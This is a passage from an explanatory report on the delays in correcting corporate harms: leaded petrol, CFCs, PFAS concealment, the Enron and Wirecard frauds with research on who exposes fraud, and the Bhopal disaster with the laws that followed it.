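That is a 60% reduction. The actual reduction reached about 98% in 1986, when the EPA cut the permitted amount to 0.1 grams. On these figures, converters account for the larger share of the decline and the limits on lead content for most of the rest. The calculation assumes that unleaded petrol would have sold just as well without the health rule. It also leaves out the political value of the car industry opposing the lead industry.

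New Zealand had good evidence of harm but did not require new cars to use unleaded petrol. Wilson and Horrocks (2008), in *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, report that in 1974 its petrol contained more lead than any other country's. In 1981 government advisers recommended removing the lead, but officials and the additive's supplier wanted a survey of the population's blood lead levels first. The health department had no environmental epidemiologists who could judge the research. In 1988 two long-term studies of New Zealand children reported worse behaviour or school performance at higher lead levels, but leaded petrol stayed on sale until 1996.

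The United States banned the last leaded petrol for road vehicles the same year, but 1986 is the better date for effective remedy. The response lag is 62 years if public evidence begins with Henderson's warnings to newspapers in October 1924. Henderson was predicting harm from exhaust rather than observing it, so a stricter reader might start with Patterson in 1965, which gives a lag of 21 years. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

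### CFCs: from a theory to a treaty

Midgley then developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. They were non-toxic, did not burn and hardly reacted with anything, and manufacturers later also used them in spray cans and foams. In the early 1970s James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, measured one of them in the air over the Atlantic with a detector he had invented. The amount was roughly what factories had released since production began, so almost nothing was destroying it.

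Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would end up. In June 1974 they proposed that it drifts up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of that light:

```
Cl  + O3  →  ClO + O2
ClO + O   →  Cl  + O2
```

A chlorine atom from CFCs is free to react again after it destroys an ozone molecule, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of them. Ozone loss lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer.

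No one has found internal records showing that the manufacturers hid evidence of ozone loss, so concealment caused no significant delay. They disputed the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, and for years they had reason to, because nobody had yet observed the ozone layer thinning. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 the estimate had fallen to 2–4%. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but world production for other uses kept growing, and DuPont largely stopped its search for substitutes around 1980.

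In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted the drop, but NASA's satellite data confirmed it, and maps of the "ozone hole" appeared in newspapers and on television. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999.

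The negotiators signed before anyone had established what caused the ozone hole. Aircraft were still flying through it that month to measure chlorine, and scientists published the results afterwards. The negotiators relied on the general 1974 theory that CFCs destroy ozone, and saw the hole as an alarming sign that the models might underestimate the loss.

Few companies made CFCs, and substitutes were possible. These facts are the usual explanation for the quick action on CFCs, but both were also true of lead. Five companies made CFCs in the United States, and about as many made lead additives. Petrol had substitutes for lead from the start.

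Three other differences seem more important. First, governments and universities owned the measurements, and no manufacturer could veto them or be their sole interpreter. Second, the makers of CFCs could expect to sell the replacements too, at higher prices, while Ethyl's main business was lead. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, publicly backed international limits in 1986. Third, American companies expected restrictions at home whatever happened abroad, partly because the NRDC had again sued the EPA to force a decision. They therefore wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules.

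The 13-year lag covers only the time until countries promised to halve production. They tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, and industrial countries ended nearly all production by 1996, a lag of 22 years. Developing countries had until 2010, a lag of 36 years.

Outside measurement also helped to enforce the ban. In 2018 American government scientists reported that the level of one CFC had been falling too slowly since 2012, which meant someone was making it again. Researchers traced much of the new gas to eastern China, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019.

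### PFAS in the companies' files

Scientists outside the industry had a clue about PFAS as early as 1968, when Donald Taves, an American researcher, reported in *Nature* that human blood contained a form of fluorine that could not have come from water or food. Hardly anyone followed it up. Grandjean (2026), in *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, notes that chemists could not reliably measure such compounds at the levels found in the environment until the late 1970s. The manufacturers, meanwhile, had medical staff, the chemicals themselves and workers who were exposed to them.

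In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared what DuPont and 3M knew about PFAS with what the public could have known. They read 39 of the companies' documents, dated between 1961 and 2006, which a lawyer had obtained in lawsuits. To find out what was public, they searched a medical database for research on PFAS toxicity up to 2002. They found 595 results, only 66 of them from before 1980.

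Their paper gives several figures for how long the companies knew of harm before it was publicly established. Its summary puts the companies 40 years ahead. A 1970 DuPont memo called PFOA "highly toxic when inhaled", but scientists did not publicly establish that it caused human disease until 2011. The results section gives at least 21 years between industry studies that showed harm and public findings. For birth defects, the paper gives more than 30 years.

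The 40-year figure is longer mainly because it runs from a toxicity finding to a verdict on diseases in people, which takes far longer to reach. The 21-year figure is a minimum and compares reports of harm on both sides. In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology found that low doses of related Teflon chemicals enlarged rats' livers, and journals began to publish more animal studies of liver damage from PFAS in the 1980s. About 20 years is therefore the better estimate of the concealment lag for liver damage. The sample is also small, at 39 documents from one lawyer's cases.

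The companies mostly kept quiet or chose the more comforting reading of a result, and the documents record few attempts to manufacture doubt like the tobacco industry's. In 1978 a DuPont doctor found raised liver enzymes far more often in workers near the Teflon process than in other employees. The company had two laboratories repeat the tests. Their results followed the same pattern, but the laboratories defined "normal" differently, and DuPont adopted the more permissive range.

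In 1981 DuPont looked at eight births to women who had worked with PFOA. Two of the babies had eye defects, and a rat study that year had also found eye abnormalities. About 3% of American babies have a birth defect of any kind, so a group of eight would include two or more by chance about once in 45 times. This was far from proof but a good reason to look further. DuPont moved women out of the exposed jobs and told staff that it knew of no evidence that the chemical caused birth defects. After a second, less worrying rat study, it let the women return the following year.

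Even published research may be unreliable when a company controls the data. Grandjean accuses 3M scientists of reporting selected results in a 2003 article on workers' health, after an earlier draft had reached very different conclusions. A 3M author rejected his complaint. By 2026, the journal had not retracted the article, which other publications had cited more than 300 times.

### From a farm to 69,000 people

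The documents came out because a West Virginia farmer, Wilbur Tennant, believed waste from a DuPont landfill was killing his cattle. His family's lawsuit, which Gaber and colleagues date to 1998, established that the company had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA. In discovery, his lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained internal documents on the chemical's effects. Tennant settled in 2001. Bilott sent the evidence to the EPA and brought a class action for people whose drinking water contained PFOA.

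Nobody had shown which diseases, if any, the chemical caused in people, a problem that had defeated many earlier plaintiffs and now faced the class action. Under an unusual settlement, DuPont paid for a study by three epidemiologists whom both sides had accepted. They were known as the C8 Science Panel, after the company's name for PFOA. If the panel found a "probable link" to a disease, DuPont would not dispute that PFOA could cause it, though each patient would still have to prove that it had caused their own illness. If the panel found no such link, class members could not sue over that disease.

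*Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* (Cordner, De La Rosa and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 69,000 people took part. In 2011 and 2012 the panel found probable links to kidney and testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. In 2017 DuPont and its spin-off Chemours agreed to pay $670.7 million to more than 3,500 people, or about $190,000 each.

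DuPont paid for this research, as Ethyl had paid for Kehoe's, but it could not choose the scientists alone or stop them from publishing. It had also accepted the consequences of the panel's findings before it knew what they were. However, the panel did not finish until 14 years after Tennant sued, and it studied only one of thousands of PFAS.

### Why the duty to report failed

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of withholding what it knew about PFOA, including evidence from 1981 that the chemical passed from a pregnant worker to her baby.

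DuPont settled in 2005 for a $10.25 million penalty, the largest civil penalty the EPA had obtained under any environmental statute, and about $6.2 million for environmental projects. Products that depended on PFOA brought in about $1 billion a year, so the settlement equalled about six days of sales. Revenue is not profit, however, and the company also faced much larger claims from residents. The EPA brought the case 23 years after the unreported finding, and only because a private lawsuit had uncovered the evidence.

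The weakness of this duty is that the company decides whether its own information is serious enough to report. In 1991 DuPont saw no health hazard in the information it had about PFOA and concluded that it did not need to notify the EPA, which therefore had no chance to challenge that judgement.

The duty to report hazards gave companies another reason not to test, since a company with no results had nothing to report. *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy* (Wilson and Schwarzman, 2009) reports that the EPA received about 300 notices of new hazards a year. Before the agency could require tests, it had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people were exposed to it, which it often couldn't do without the tests. In the first 15 years it reviewed about 1,200 of the 62,000 chemicals already in use when the law passed.

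When a company did report to regulators, the report could still have a large effect. In 1997 3M tested samples from American blood banks, expecting to use them as an unexposed comparison for its workers. The samples contained PFOS, another PFAS, which the company used in Scotchgard fabric protector. 3M told the EPA in 1998. Two years later, under pressure from regulators and worried about liability, it announced that it would stop making PFOS.

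In 2006, the European Union gave chemical manufacturers an incentive to look for hazards by passing REACH, a law that requires them to supply safety data on chemicals they want to sell. A company without that data may lose its market. The data still come largely from the companies, so REACH does more to stop them from avoiding research into hazards than to stop them from lying about what they find. In 2016, the US Congress gave the EPA broader powers to order tests.

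### Limits and settlements since 2002

In 2006 eight manufacturers agreed with the EPA to stop making and using PFOA by 2015. The correction lag from the 1970 memo to 2015 is 45 years. The agreement was voluntary, so a stricter end date is 2020, when the EPA required companies to seek its approval before resuming most uses. Exposure continues after both dates because PFOA does not break down in water or soil, and its level in a person's blood takes about three years to halve.

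The amount of PFOA that American authorities considered acceptable in drinking water fell enormously:

| Year | Limit or guideline | PFOA, nanograms per litre |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | West Virginia | 150,000 |
| 2006 | EPA, for sites DuPont had contaminated | 500 |
| 2009 | EPA, provisional advice | 400 |
| 2016 | EPA, lifetime advice (PFOA and PFOS combined) | 70 |
| 2022 | EPA, interim advice | 0.004 |
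| 2024 | EPA, first enforceable limit | 4 |

New evidence explains much of this, especially research on children's immune systems, but regulators can also reach very different limits from the same experiment. They usually start from a dose that seems safe in animals, divide it by safety factors, and convert the result into a concentration in water:

```
limit = safe daily dose × share allowed from water / water drunk per kg of body weight
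```

Figures collected by Cordner and colleagues show how much a PFOA limit depends on the assumed water intake and the share of PFOA that comes from water. The EPA in 2016, Vermont and Alaska all used the same mouse study and the same safe dose, 20 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The EPA assumed a breastfeeding woman who drinks 0.054 litres per kilogram a day and gets 20% of her PFOA from water, which gives 74 nanograms per litre. Vermont assumed an infant, who drinks 0.175 litres per kilogram a day, and got 23. Alaska, setting a standard for groundwater cleanup, assumed a young child who gets all of her PFOA from water, and got 385. The rounded limits were 70, 20 and 400 nanograms per litre.

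The EPA's 2024 limit for PFOA, 4 parts per trillion, was about as low as laboratories could then reliably measure. The agency set the same limit for PFOS and also limited several other PFAS. In May 2025 it said it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but extend the deadline for water suppliers to meet them from 2029 to 2031. It also said it would withdraw the limits for the other PFAS. Grandjean, writing in October 2026, still considered governments' rules insufficient.

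Water suppliers have won far more from the manufacturers than the EPA did. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay them at least $10.3 billion over 13 years. DuPont and two companies descended from it agreed that year to pay them $1.185 billion, 72 times what DuPont paid the EPA in 2005. In August 2025, the DuPont companies also agreed to a settlement with New Jersey worth up to $2 billion. Most of this money pays for testing, filters and cleanup, so it reduces people's exposure rather than compensating anyone for illness.

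Manufacturers replaced PFOA mostly with other PFAS, about which outsiders again knew little. DuPont's replacement, GenX, was in the drinking water of Wilmington, North Carolina, for years before residents learned of it in 2017, after government and university scientists had tested the river upstream. In 2025, the EPA said it would withdraw its limits on GenX and other chemicals.

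## Short sellers, journalists and employees: Enron and Wirecard

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt 14 months after a newspaper first questioned its profits. Wirecard, a German payments company, lasted five years after such questions began. Even five years was fast compared with the time it took to correct the harms of cigarettes or asbestos. In both frauds, much of the pressure came from reporters, employees and investors who were betting that the shares would fall. American regulators stepped in late, and German regulators began by investigating the critics.

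### Betting on a fall

A short seller must eventually buy back the shares she borrowed and sold, and return them to the lender. Her profit is:

```
profit = shares × (sale price - repurchase price) - borrowing fees - dividends
```

She owes the lender any dividends the company pays during the loan. Suppose she borrows 10,000 shares and sells them at $50 each, for $500,000. If the company turns out to be a fraud and the price falls to $2, she can buy the shares back for $20,000 and make $480,000 before costs.

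She can also be right and still go broke. If the price first rises to $100, she has lost $500,000 on paper, and her broker will demand more collateral. If she can't supply it, the broker closes the bet at $100, and she takes the loss even if the shares are worthless a year later. Someone who buys a share can lose only the purchase price, but a short seller's possible loss has no limit, and she pays fees for as long as she waits.

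A short seller who finds a fraud wants others to know about it soon because she profits if they believe her, but that profit also gives people a reason to doubt her. A reporter at a respected newspaper is more credible, but seldom has months to spend on one company's accounts. Employees may have documents that would prove the fraud, but they risk their jobs by showing them to anyone.

An insider without allies may fail to expose a fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), a study of how American frauds came to light, describes Michael Vines, a former bookkeeper at the hospital company HealthSouth. He reportedly took his concerns to the company's auditor, which ignored them. In early 2003 he wrote on a Yahoo message board that HealthSouth had invented assets to fool its auditors. Another user replied that anyone who really knew this would have shorted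 the stock.

### Enron, 2000 to 2002

When Enron signed a long-term energy contract, it could immediately record all the profit it expected over the contract's life. This method, called mark-to-market accounting, was legal, but many contracts had no market price to check the estimate against. Enron also used partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts.

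On 20 September 2000 Jonathan Weil reported in the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* that much of the energy traders' recent profit consisted of such estimates. Jim Chanos, a short seller who managed a hedge fund, heard about the article and read Enron's filings. He calculated that the company earned about 7% a year on its capital, which was probably less than the capital cost it. He could not work out from the footnotes what the partnerships did. He began shorting the shares in November, and at the end of January 2001 they still traded at about $80.

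Chanos then tipped off Bethany McLean at *Fortune*, who asked in March 2001 how Enron made its money. Before her article appeared, Jeffrey Skilling, the chief executive, called her unethical, and three executives flew to New York to persuade her editors not to run it. Kenneth Lay, the chairman, complained that her source would profit if the shares fell, which was true but did not answer her question. Another short seller tipped off Peter Eavis of the website TheStreet.com, who wrote about Enron's "related entities" on 9 May.

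Skilling resigned on 14 August. The next day Sherron Watkins, a vice president who worked for Fastow, sent Lay an unsigned memo warning that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay asked the company's usual law firm to look into it, and the firm saw no need for a fuller investigation. The public did not learn of the memo until January 2002, six weeks after the bankruptcy. Dyck and colleagues therefore credit the Texas edition with exposing Enron, although the press called Watkins the whistleblower.

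On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. Over the next few days two *Wall Street Journal* reporters, Rebecca Smith and John Emshwiller, used documents from people close to the company to describe Fastow's partnerships. Enron acknowledged on 22 October that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was making inquiries. In November it cut its reported profits since 1997 by $586 million, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy.

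At least one senior employee had objected to the partnerships much earlier. Vincent Kaminski, Enron's head of research, later testified that in June 1999 he had warned against one of the first, because Fastow had a conflict of interest and Enron was bound to come off worse. If that marks first internal knowledge, and Eavis's article marks public evidence, the concealment lag was 23 months and the response lag seven. (Weil's article came earlier but was about trading profits, which is a separate claim.)

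Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after another huge accounting fraud emerged, at the telephone company WorldCom. The act stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also required companies to set up a confidential channel for complaints about accounting, and made it illegal to punish employees for reporting fraud.

### Wirecard, 2015 to 2020

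Wirecard processed card payments. It said that much of its profit came from partner companies that handled payments on its behalf, mostly in Asia and Dubai, and that trustees managed the accounts holding the money. In April 2015 Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* began a series of articles about gaps in Wirecard's financial statements.

In February 2016, short sellers writing anonymously as Zatarra Research published a long report accusing Wirecard of fraud and money laundering. The shares fell by up to a quarter in a day. BaFin, the German financial regulator, investigated whether the short sellers were manipulating the market. The price recovered and kept rising, so anyone who had sold short at about €40 before the report and held on would have been losing about €150 a share by September 2018.

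The evidence that the early critics lacked came from Singapore. In 2018 Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's office there, heard from a colleague that finance staff were forging contracts and invoices. He helped start an investigation, and in May an outside law firm reported signs of forgery. Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, then took charge of the matter. Gill left under pressure that autumn, but he had kept copies of the documents. His mother contacted journalists, and on 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* published the first of its articles based on them.

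The shares lost about 40% in under three weeks. On 18 February BaFin banned investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard for two months, saying the company was important to the economy and that the price swings threatened confidence in the market. Germany had never imposed such a ban to protect a single company. In April BaFin also filed a criminal complaint against McCrum, his colleague Stefania Palma and several short sellers. Prosecutors dropped the case against the two journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

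In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal spreadsheets listing customers of one of Wirecard's partners. Many of those customers said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit meant to clear its name, but in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm the partners' profits were real. On 18 June Wirecard announced that its regular auditor, EY, could not confirm the existence of €1.9 billion in cash. The two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money said the account documents were false. Wirecard conceded on 22 June that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later.

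The earliest known internal document on the forgeries is the law firm's report of May 2018, three years after McCrum's first articles. The people who forged the invoices knew earlier, and prosecutors date the scheme to 2015 at the latest. The response lag was five years, whether counted from the articles or from the prosecutors' date.

Marsalek fled in June 2020 and is still missing. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, had been in custody for over six years by November 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026). He has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 and says Marsalek deceived him, a defence the judges called baseless in September 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The judges plan to give their verdict on Braun and two co-defendants on 14 January 2027, and Braun wants to speak for a whole day first, according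 to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

*Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (Moechel, 2026) puts the damage at about €24 billion. That is close to Wirecard's peak market value, so it probably includes paper gains. About 50,000 shareholders are likely to get nothing, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München*.

### Who finds frauds

Enron and Wirecard are famous partly because journalists played such a large role, so they may not be typical. The final version of the study by Dyck and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, covers 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started from shareholder lawsuits, left out those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news items per case to find who first exposed the alleged fraud.

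In 64 cases it was the company's own management or board. The table covers the main groups responsible for the other 152, with figures from the 2007 draft for comparison.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share, 2007 draft | Share, final version | Median length of fraud, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 17% | 17 months |
| Short sellers | 6% | 14.5% | 14 months |
| Financial analysts | 14% | 14% | 9 months |
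| Industry regulators and other agencies | 16% | 13% | 14 months |
| Journalists | 14% | 13% | 16 months |
| Auditors | 14% | 10.5% | 20 months |
| SEC | 6% | 7% | 23 months |

Between the two versions, the researchers cut the sample from 230 cases to 216 and recoded every case, which explains most of the small changes. The short sellers' share more than doubled because the researchers changed how they credited cases to short sellers. Short sellers rarely announce themselves, so the researchers looked for unusual rises in short selling before each fraud emerged. For the draft, they found 16 such cases, reread them, and credited short sellers with eight. The final version used a different statistical test and credited short sellers with 17 extra cases, including ten in which the company had made the disclosure.

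Without this adjustment, short sellers exposed five frauds out of 142, or 3.5%. A rise in short selling shows that somebody expected bad news, but not that short sellers revealed it. Their true share probably lies between 3.5% and 14.5%. The draft also ranked short sellers, along with analysts, as the fastest to expose a fraud, but in the final version they were no faster than average.

Journalists were more important in the largest cases. When the researchers weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed, the journalists' share rose to 24%. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* exposed ten of the 11 frauds that daily newspapers uncovered, so the press may be unlikely to expose a fraud at a less prominent company.

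The typical fraud lasted a little over a year, much shorter than the lags for asbestos or lead. But the figures understate the true length because the researchers counted no fraud as lasting more than three years. Also, when companies corrected their accounts, the corrections covered an average of 223 more days than the lawsuits did, according to the draft.

### Paying employees to talk

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, though they had some of the worst incentives. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became public, the employee reported losing their job, quitting under duress or having their duties changed significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

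Insiders also have few legal ways to profit from what they know. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried shorting its stock but stopped when he realized this was insider trading. He then offered his information to a short seller, a newspaper and a plaintiffs' lawyer, but got only a small consulting contract from the lawyer.

The main exception in those years was fraud against the US government. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes it can receive 15–30% of the money recovered. Three employees in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Weak lawsuits were no more common in health care, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged false accusations.

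This is good evidence that money matters, but the sample is small. The percentages imply that employees exposed about seven of 17 health care frauds. Dyck and colleagues checked whether heavier regulation or flatter hierarchies in health care could explain the difference, and found they did not. A 2007 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research also mentions the worry that rewards could make colleagues distrust one another. The researchers knew of no sign of this but thought it needed study.

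The researchers found no effect from the Sarbanes-Oxley protections against retaliation for employees, although the share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals. In 2010 Congress added rewards for people who report securities fraud to the SEC. They can receive 10–30% of the penalties in cases worth more than $1 million.

### The frauds nobody finds

Counts of who exposed a fraud leave out the frauds that no one exposed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to estimate how many there are. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After Enron, all of them had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers searched them for the next scandal. If this scrutiny exposed every fraud that Andersen's former clients had already begun, then:

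```
share of frauds normally detected =
    share of other companies caught / share of Andersen's former clients caught
```

If, for example, 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients were caught, the normal detection rate would be a third. The researchers' best estimate is also a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They infer that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. In their 2014 draft, they estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven companies committed fraud.

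The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies before 2001. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. The extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, in which case the true detection rate is below a third. But new auditors could blame old problems on Andersen, so they may have reported some that they would otherwise have let pass. That would make hidden fraud look more common than it is.

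### The case against short sellers

A short seller can profit from a false accusation as well as a true one if she buys the shares back before anyone checks the claim. The legal scholar Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on companies published on the investment website Seeking Alpha. On average, the shares fell and then rebounded sharply, as they would after a false alarm.

BaFin also had some reason for suspicion in 2019. Traders had bet against Wirecard shortly before the *Financial Times* articles appeared, and the company later produced a recording in which an investor seemed to know when the next article would appear. A law firm hired by the newspaper found no evidence that its reporters had colluded with short sellers.

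Evidence also suggests that short sellers are often right. Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou studied companies that the SEC had accused of misstating their accounts and found that short positions began to build about 19 months before the public learned of the problem. These positions were larger when the misconduct was worse, and the misconduct was discovered faster when there was more short selling.

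On this evidence, banning short selling is a poor remedy for false reports. A ban stops honest short sellers as well as dishonest ones, and it gives investors the impression that the regulator has checked the company. Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano studied the bans that many countries imposed during the 2008 financial crisis. They found that the bans made trading more expensive, made prices slower to reflect bad news, and in most countries did not hold prices up.

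Requiring authors to give their names and disclose their bets would deal more directly with the abuse that Mitts found. But it would also remove some of their protection against companies willing to retaliate. Wirecard's critics faced private investigators and hacking attempts.

### Why the stock market tolerated cigarettes

A share is worth what investors expect to get from the company's future profits. If the profits are false, exposing the fraud wipes out much of the share's value. A cigarette company's profits were real. Proof that its product killed people would hurt shareholders only so far as customers stopped buying or courts made the company pay:

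```
loss to shareholders = profit on lost sales + expected damages and penalties
```

For decades both terms were small, because many smokers were addicted and kept buying, and the tobacco companies paid them nothing in court until the 1990s. A short seller who had read Claude Teague's 1953 survey of the cancer research would have been right about the cancer but lost heavily on the trade. The economist Jeremy Siegel calculated that Philip Morris returned nearly 20% a year from 1957 to 2003, more than any other surviving member of the original S&P 500 index.

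Securities law sometimes turns harm to outsiders into a loss for shareholders. In 35% of the frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, the company had failed to tell investors about some other breach of the law. For example, when the Justice Department charged the auction house Sotheby's with fixing prices, shareholders sued the company for not telling them that much of its revenue depended on the scheme. Customers had paid the inflated prices, and shareholders had benefited until the authorities intervened. Securities law helps outsiders in this way only if the harm is already illegal and someone is likely to enforce the law.

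Fraud is also easier to prove than a link between smoking and cancer. For five years, short sellers had a strong incentive to expose Wirecard, but the company collapsed within days once two banks denied holding the money it claimed to have.

Investors do react to a harmful product once they expect it to cost the company money. In July 2018 a jury ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $4.69 billion to 22 women who blamed its talc for their ovarian cancer. That December Reuters reported that the company had known for decades that its talc sometimes contained asbestos. The company denied the report, but its shares fell 10% in a day, reducing its market value by about $40 billion. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling talc-based baby powder in the United States and Canada in 2020, and in the rest of the world in 2023.

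## Industrial disasters as triggers

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas into the streets around it. Within two years, the US Congress passed a law requiring factories to tell their neighbours which dangerous chemicals they kept. The soil and groundwater around the Bhopal plant are still contaminated 42 years after the leak. Disasters can force a correction much faster than lawsuits or epidemiology, but their effects are erratic and often benefit people other than the victims.

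### From disaster to law

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for anything that suddenly pushes a problem onto a government's agenda, including a powerful symbol or a politician's own experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea in 1997 so that researchers could test it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his definition, which requires the event to be sudden and relatively rare. It must harm a definable place or community, or reveal that such harm is possible. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand which will have any effect.

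The theory has four steps:

1. News of the event reaches officials and the public together, so the firms involved have no time to prepare.
2. Groups that already wanted stricter rules present the event as proof that policy has failed, while their opponents try to contain the debate.
3. The problem moves from public discussion to the formal agenda of a legislature or agency, and then to the short list of matters it is about to decide.
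4. Officials adopt one of the proposals on offer, if they act before attention fades.

The last step is more likely when an organised group has a proposal ready. Congress had been deadlocked for years over oil spill legislation when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

A disaster is also more likely to force a correction when the culprit is clear. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, contrasts the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. After the spill, when television showed oiled birds, oil companies' representatives appeared before Congress less often. The nuclear accident did no visible damage, and the industry came forward to argue that its safety systems had worked.

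The victims' political weight also matters. The political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram argued in 1993 that politicians treat groups according to their power and public image. This condition is hard to test because it is tempting to judge the victims' political weight only after seeing who got help.

Birkland now considers his original theory too mechanical. He had assumed that people learn what caused a disaster from the disaster itself, but advocates often use it to promote proposals they already had. After the attacks of September 11, Congress passed the Patriot Act long before the official commission reported on what had gone wrong, and the political right had wanted much of the act for years.

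### Bhopal

Three safety experts from Union Carbide, the American parent company, inspected the Bhopal plant in 1982. *The Crime of Union Carbide*, a campaign group's history, dates their visit to May, three months after a gas leak had injured 16 workers. In their report, quoted by Ayres and Rohatgi (1987) in *Bhopal*, the experts wrote that valves often leaked and that workers cleaned filters without inserting slip blinds, the metal sheets that seal off a section of pipe. They also thought that material from a pollution-control unit could contaminate a storage tank. The plant's manager later said that he had dealt with all of these problems.

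The tank that leaked held methyl isocyanate, or MIC, which reacts violently with water. Workers were washing pipes that night, again without a slip blind, and water probably reached the tank that way. Union Carbide blames sabotage, a theory that numerous independent sources have disputed, according to Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*. The safeguards failed one after another:

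| Safeguard | On the night of the leak |
|---|---|
| Refrigeration, to slow any reaction | Out of use for months |
| Spare tank | Nobody opened the connecting valve |
| Scrubber, to neutralise gas | Shut down, and too small for a leak of this size |
| Flare, to burn gas | Disconnected, with a piece of pipe missing |
| Water curtain | Reached 12–15 metres; the gas escaped at 33 metres |
| Public siren | Sounded for about five minutes, then stayed off until 2.30 a.m. |

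Broughton puts the immediate deaths at about 3,800 and cites reports of 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades.

Rajkumar Keswani, a local journalist, had been publishing warnings about the plant since September 1982. If the inspectors' report marks first internal knowledge and his first article marks public evidence, the concealment lag was four months. The response lag was just over two years, and it ended because the disaster closed the plant. (The inspectors expected leaks that would hurt workers. Nothing in the passages that Ayres and Rohatgi quote predicts a cloud over the city.)

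American unions and environmental groups already had a proposal, having won right-to-know laws in Philadelphia in 1981 and New Jersey in 1983. In August 1985, Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, leaked a different chemical and put about 100 people in hospital. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) traces the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of October 1986 to this leak and the one at Bhopal.

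The act requires local emergency plans and reports on stored chemicals. It also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of how much of each listed chemical a factory releases every year. When the government published the first figures in 1989, the companies named lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value in a day, according to the economist James Hamilton. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999. The whole decline can't be attributed to the inventory, because other pollution rules became stricter over the same period and factories estimate their own releases.

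India also adopted an Environment Protection Act in 1986 and amended its Factories Act in 1987. But the people of Bhopal received little compensation. The Indian government made itself their sole legal representative, although it owned 22% of the subsidiary that ran the plant. In 1989 it accepted $470 million from Union Carbide, whose shares rose 7% on the news. By 2003 the families of the dead had received an average of $2,200. By comparison, Exxon spent about $2 billion cleaning up after the *Exxon Valdez*, which ran aground a few weeks after the Bhopal settlement.

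The clean-up in Bhopal has hardly begun. Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2026) reports that contractors removed 337 tonnes of stored waste in January 2025 and had burned it by June. About 900 tonnes of ash are still in storage, and a court is examining whether it contains mercury. The state government says it disposed of the waste safely. Malviya's *Bhopal gas tragedy* (2026) reports that survivors' groups say contamination extends over at least 40 square kilometres and want an independent assessment.

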